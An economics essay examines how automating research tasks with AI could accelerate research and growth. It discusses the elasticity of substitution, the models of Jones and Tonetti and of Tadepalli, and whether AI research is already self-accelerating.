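σ is higher when measured over five years than over a month, because laboratories take time to adapt. A laboratory that suddenly gets unlimited free analysis still has the same microscopes, staff and plans, so at first it can only analyse its existing assays more thoroughly. Over the next year it can replace those assays with ones that produce far more data from each sample, since analysis time no longer matters. Over five years it can hire different people and choose questions that need fewer samples. Each change lets the plentiful work do more of what the scarce work used to do.

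Substitution can also happen between organisations. Using data on individual factories, Oberfield and Raval estimated a higher σ for US manufacturing as a whole than for a typical factory. When labour becomes expensive, each factory changes its methods a little, and customers also move to factories that use less labour. In science, funders could similarly move money towards groups and fields where AI can do more of the work. This would raise measured output, although patients might not want a shift from cancer trials to computer simulations.

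The GitHub estimate covers about seven months after each developer adopted autocomplete, which is too short for most reorganisation, so it may understate how much AI can eventually stand in for other work. Short-run and long-run estimates may differ less for AI research, where a company can change its methods in weeks, than for a hospital or a particle physics laboratory.

σ could also fall, because AI will probably first take over the tasks that are easy to separate from the rest and easy to work around. The tasks that remain may have no substitute. For example, no amount of analysis can replace an ethics board's approval. Nearly every model assumes a single σ for all tasks and periods, which hides both effects.

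### A randomized experiment

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies measure substitution directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and of computing power for experiments. Random assignment would prevent managers from favouring the best teams with more computing power, and would avoid the problem of prices and technology changing at the same time.

Its main disadvantage is cost, and small changes would not reveal much. The table shows how a team's output changes when the team gets more researchers but the same computing power, assuming that the two inputs start out equally important and that doubling both would double output.

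| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 times the output | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.82 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.33 times |

With twice the researchers, predicted research output differs by only about 12 percentage points between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. Output also depends a great deal on luck. If it typically varied by half from one team to another, telling these two values apart would take roughly 250 teams in each group, probably more than any AI company has. With ten times the researchers, far fewer teams would be enough, but no company would reassign that many people at random.

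Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper alternative to human labour. This also makes large changes practical, because a company can increase a team's budget for agents tenfold without hiring anyone. The result would apply to human researchers only if AI labour combined with experiments in the same way as human labour does.

An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, or with twice of both. The three answers are just enough to work out the relative importance of the two inputs, how quickly returns diminish when both grow together, and σ. But managers' estimates would have to be accurate enough to distinguish 1.33 from 1.46, and the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. A survey could still show whether extra researchers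 would help a company a lot or be nearly useless without more computing power.

These proposals all concern labour and experimental computing. To measure how far AI can stand in for the remaining human work, a company would have to vary AI labour and the number of people separately while holding experimental computing fixed. It could give a random half of its teams ten times the usual budget for agents, then give an extra researcher to a random half of the teams in each group. The elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, σ, would be below one if the extra researcher raised output by a larger percentage in the teams with plentiful agents, and above one if the percentage was smaller there, which would mean the agents were already replacing part of what the extra person could do. The experiment would have to last long enough for teams to change how they work, because in the first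 few weeks it would measure only how well agents fit into the old routine.

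## What happens as the last human tasks are automated

Knowing σ exactly would give only the ceiling on the speedup at a particular automated share. How much research speeds up over the next ten years also depends on how quickly that share rises and what happens as it approaches one. Charles Jones argues that the large gains come late, because growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. His critics expect AI to remove most of them within a few years.

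### Sudden jumps and steady halvings

With σ at 0.25, the ceiling is 2.5 when AI can do half of the work, 21.5 at 90 percent and 464 at 99 percent. On a graph against the automated share, the ceiling seems to barely rise until the end, but it grows by the same factor, about 2.5, each time the human share halves.

| Halvings | Work left for people | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
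| 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 40 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 102 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 256 |

Each halving of the remaining human tasks multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, 2^(1/(1−σ)), so the first halving raises it by the same proportion as the sixth. The factor is 2.5 here, but it would be about 2 with σ near zero and 4 at σ = 0.5.

Whether the gains feel sudden therefore depends on the timing. Suppose AI takes over another 5 percent of the original work every year. The human share then takes ten years to halve the first time, five the second and two and a half the third, so the ceiling rises fastest shortly before the human work runs out. If the human share instead halves every two years, the ceiling grows by a steady 41 percent or so a year.

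If AI labour is limited, research output may not rise as fast as the ceiling. With 100 units of AI labour for each unit of human labour, a laboratory's capacity at an automated share of 99 percent is 101, compared with a ceiling of 464.

### When AI can do the last step

In *Automation, Partial and Full* (2022), the economist Jakub Growiec studies tasks with several steps. While people still have to do one of the steps, better machines increase the demand for human labor. Once machines can do every step, they change from complements to human labor into substitutes for it.

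In the drug project, AI might do all of the data analysis except deciding which odd readings come from a contaminated plate. The more analysis AI does, the more work there is for the person who makes that decision. If AI learns to recognise contaminated plates, the laboratory no longer needs that person for the analysis. If the law requires a person to sign off, however, the task stays partly human.

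The task model has a similar switch for research as a whole. The table describes an organisation with 100 researchers and 100,000 units of AI labour, and sets σ to 0.25.

| Automated share | Effective researchers | Gain from hiring one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 252 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2,150 | 21.5 |
| 99% | 45,000 | about 410 |
| 99.9% | 100,100 | 1 |
| 100% | 100,100 | 1 |

A new researcher becomes more useful as automation increases, until AI can do about 99 percent of the work, because the few remaining tasks limit what an enormous amount of AI labour can produce. At 99.9 percent, people can easily cover the remaining tasks, and a new researcher adds no more than one unit of AI labour would. This drop in usefulness therefore comes shortly before full automation, and it would come earlier with less AI labour.

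### Jones and Tonetti's accounts of the past

Jones and Tonetti's estimate that US business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth without further automation after 1950 starts from a simple formula:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Machines' lead is how much faster they improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1 percent a year, an average capital share of 0.35 and a lead of 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the lead by the capital share and adding the baseline gives growth of about 1.2 percent a year, nearly all of it from machines.

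If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvement in the machines would have hardly mattered. This is the Baumol effect again, and in this account the US avoided it only by constantly giving machines new tasks.

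The estimate has changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version put the loss at essentially all of the growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. The March draft also gives figures for individual industries, from 20 percent for computers since 1987 to 57 percent for motor vehicles.

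### A flywheel with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model of the whole economy. In the model, research turns money into ideas, which make machines much better at every task and people slightly better. Firms give a task to machines once that is cheaper than paying people. The economy then produces more, which pays for more machines and research, and the cycle repeats. They set σ to 0.3 and assume that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Charles Jones estimated for the US economy.

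What happens in the long run depends on how good machines can become at the hardest tasks.

| Future | Tasks left for people | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| Ever-approaching automation | Shrink towards zero but never reach it | Stays near 37% | Very high or explosive |
| Incomplete automation | 3% for ever | Falls to zero | About 0.5% a year |

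If automation stays incomplete, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, but only after large gains. If people always had to do 3 percent of the work in a research field, the ceiling at σ = 0.3 would still be about 150 effective researchers per person.

The speed depends on how fast machines improve, and Jones and Tonetti run the model with two values. In the first, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they had across US business. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, according to the March draft, although its graph seems to reach that rate closer to 2060. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The three futures look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which one the economy was heading for.

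In the second version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. Slides that Charles Jones presented in May have slightly higher figures, with growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast version.

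A formula from the March draft shows how close the two versions are to the point where growth eventually explodes:

strength of the cycle ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

In this formula, x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 percent is how fast people improve at their tasks, and 3 percent is how fast total output grows at the start. In the ever-approaching case, growth eventually explodes if the result is above one. The result is 0.98 at the historical rate of 1.7 percent and about 2.1 at the computer industry's rate of 4 percent.

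The slow version is therefore much less stable than its growth figures suggest. Raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 1.75 percent, or raising σ slightly, would be enough to bring the result to one, and at σ = 0.5 it is 1.3. Growth in the slow version eventually rises to 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. The model's robust result is that weak links delay the acceleration rather than prevent it.

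### Tadepalli's two conditions

AI research involves few physical tasks, so it can speed up sooner than the whole economy. Tadepalli finds that it could keep accelerating through better AI alone, without any more researchers or computers, only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough and also becomes cheap enough to run.

The remaining human tasks limit progress if AI becomes cheaper to run but takes over few new tasks. Computing power limits it if AI learns new tasks but costs as much to run as before, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. Both problems get worse over time because ideas get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of the total research done so far has to more than double both the ceiling that human tasks set on the number of effective researchers and the AI labour that the same computers can supply.

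Tadepalli estimates the increase in AI labour by combining four studies of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed task has fallen. On average, the same computers could do about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. Research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates is 1.07, so doubling research raises the supply of AI labour about 2.1-fold, which only just meets the condition.

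It is harder to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. For his estimate, Tadepalli treats METR's time horizon as the cutoff between the tasks AI can do and those it can't. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days.

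Tadepalli then uses METR's test tasks to estimate how many working hours go into long tasks. Among those that take people more than four hours, each doubling of length leaves about 40 percent of the hours in longer tasks. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He counts only the software share because the question is what happens when the number of computers is fixed. With σ at 0.61, this gives a return of 3.45, so a doubling of research raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

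The value of σ makes little difference to whether this condition holds. With σ near zero, the same inputs give a return of about 1.35, which is still above one. A low σ lowers the ceiling at any given automated share, but the ceiling can still rise fast enough if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly.

That speed estimate is fragile, however. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured times take longer than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 percent of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear goals, unlike much research.

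Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold and progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| AI takes over tasks fast enough but stays too expensive | 37% |
| AI becomes cheap enough but takes over tasks too slowly | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

He stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. A more reliable finding is that the cost of running AI was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains accelerated, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains did.

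Even if both conditions hold, a lack of computing power for experiments could stall progress. The model could also be too pessimistic, because it treats AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions as only a gain in efficiency.

### Is the acceleration already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues instead look at how strong the cycle is now. A better model raises research effort, which improves algorithms, which lead to a better model. They measure model quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that the cycle sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

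One estimate of how far AI companies are from this threshold uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI probably gave engineers little or no advantage. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold of 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold rise.

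The true figure was probably lower than 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers are very likely too high. In addition, making staff four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold, because experiments also need computing power. If that productivity gain makes AI research progress 2.15 times as fast, as Redwood Research calculated, the return is about 5 percent per point.

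However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity rose from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, it grew by an average of 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain because it is based on the assumption that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. But the share of OpenAI's research computing used by its internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than algorithms improve, each unit of effort brings less progress, and the threshold should be higher.

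This result is compatible with Tadepalli's. He calculates what happens in the long run, when AI supplies nearly all research labour and the human share keeps shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues measure a period when people still did much of the work, so a better model had less effect on the total. The cycle could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough once AI does more of the research.

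An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until another part becomes the bottleneck. Some parts have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate first, because algorithms are easy to test.

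*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also considers feedback through the rest of the economy. Better AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computers, which improve AI further. Several cycles that are each too weak to sustain themselves can be self-sustaining together. In the simplest version that Cunningham and colleagues derive from this work, the strengths of the cycles must sum to more than one. At a return of 9 percent per index point, the AI research cycle has a strength of about 0.56, so the cycles that run through the economy would have to contribute more than about 0.44.

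Cunningham and colleagues expect those economic cycles to be slower because earning money and building data centres take time. Davidson and colleagues also set bottlenecks aside in their main analysis, so it shows how strong the feedback could be if no essential human task held it back.

### How long does a halving take?

Much of the disagreement between economists and people who expect rapid change comes down to how long it takes for the human share to halve. The sources imply very different answers:

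| Source | Work covered | Time for the human share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | US private business, 1950–2023 | About 40 years |
| Jones and Tonetti | US computer industry, 1987–2017 | About 17 years |
| Anthropic | Its AI research, February–August 2026 | About 14 months |
| Tadepalli | AI research, based on time horizons since 2023 | About 100 days |

These figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic's is based on the share of work that AI leads, and people still supervise that work. Tadepalli's comes from tests with clear goals, and it would be about 220 days if only software progress counted. The historical figures come from ChatGPT's judgements about whole industries. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the difference between 40 years and 14 months.

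In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model is not specific to AI. The model draws on decades of data, so it can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last few years. In the model, new ideas also improve machines at all tasks together, whereas a company would aim its research at the task that is holding it back. AI may also change how discovery works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier results.

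Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population. In the task model, more digital workers help only with tasks that AI can do, so this is another argument that the automated share will rise quickly. A different suggestion is that AI could help people with the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a machine or a person does each task, but a biologist who still judges a strange result herself may do it faster with AI. They also assume that people improve at their remaining tasks by 0.5 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, with everything else unchanged, the strength of the cycle in the slow version would be about 1.5 instead of 0.98. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

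The blog Bayesian Investor puts more weight on how general AI has become. Each earlier machine had to be designed for one task, while one AI system can learn many. The author predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030, and that economic growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Other things, such as energy, rather than human labour, would then limit growth.

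The blog attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to his low σ. But in the formula for the strength of the cycle, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the effect of automation by 60 percent, while moving from the historical automation rate to the computer industry's rate more than doubles it. The blog's own forecast also depends mainly on faster automation, so its argument for that forecast is stronger than its explanation of Jones's slow growth.

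Jones and Tonetti can reply that the explosion still takes until about 2060 in the fast version of their model, which already applies the computer industry's pace to everything, including kindergartens and dementia care. They can also point out that as computers became far more powerful, their share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, which suggests that plentiful computing left other bottlenecks in place.

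Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for them. The last few percent of a task can be slow to automate. A car that handles 99 percent of situations still needs a driver, and many research tasks have similarly rare but serious exceptions.

The history of computers may not apply to AI research. AI models have kept taking over new kinds of work since 2023, whereas a faster chip in 1995 did not enable computers to choose hypotheses. The fall in computers' share of income is evidence that σ is below one, but it is weak evidence of how quickly AI will take over the tasks that computers did not automate.

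Critics also argue that companies will redesign work so that the human steps disappear. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this by treating each new method as an improvement in machines. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, but they went from hand tools to an ox and plough and then to a tractor guided by GPS. The historical automation rate therefore already includes many redesigns, but it does not include redesigns that happen faster than before, such as replacing an assay with a simulation that an AI system wrote in an afternoon.

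Redesign can also create human work. Jones and Tonetti keep the set of tasks fixed and note that adding an essential task to a chain of complementary tasks could reduce output. AI companies now need people to monitor agents and investigate their mistakes, tasks that hardly existed a few years ago. If new tasks like these appear as quickly as AI automates old ones, the human share stops shrinking.

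Some fields could progress quickly even if the whole economy grows slowly. Conversable Economist expects AI's effect on total growth to look modest for a couple of decades, but says researchers may make faster progress against diseases such as cancer. Charles Jones warns that harm could also come sooner than the benefits, because damaging one step in a process can be enough to stop the whole process. An AI system that is only good at software could help someone attack a bank or a virology laboratory long before AI can run either.

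Both sides could be right about different parts of one project. In the laboratory with the 100-hour week, analysis used to take 60 hours and bench work 40. Suppose that the human share of the analysis halves every 100 days, as in Tadepalli's estimate, and that of the bench work halves every 40 years, as in US business since 1950. With σ at 0.25 and plentiful AI labour, each researcher could do the work of up to 3.5 researchers after two years, but only up to 5.4 after twenty. Most of the gain would come in the first two years, and bench work would then limit the laboratory for decades. If robots instead halved the human share of the bench work every five years, each researcher could do the work of up to about 137 after twenty years.
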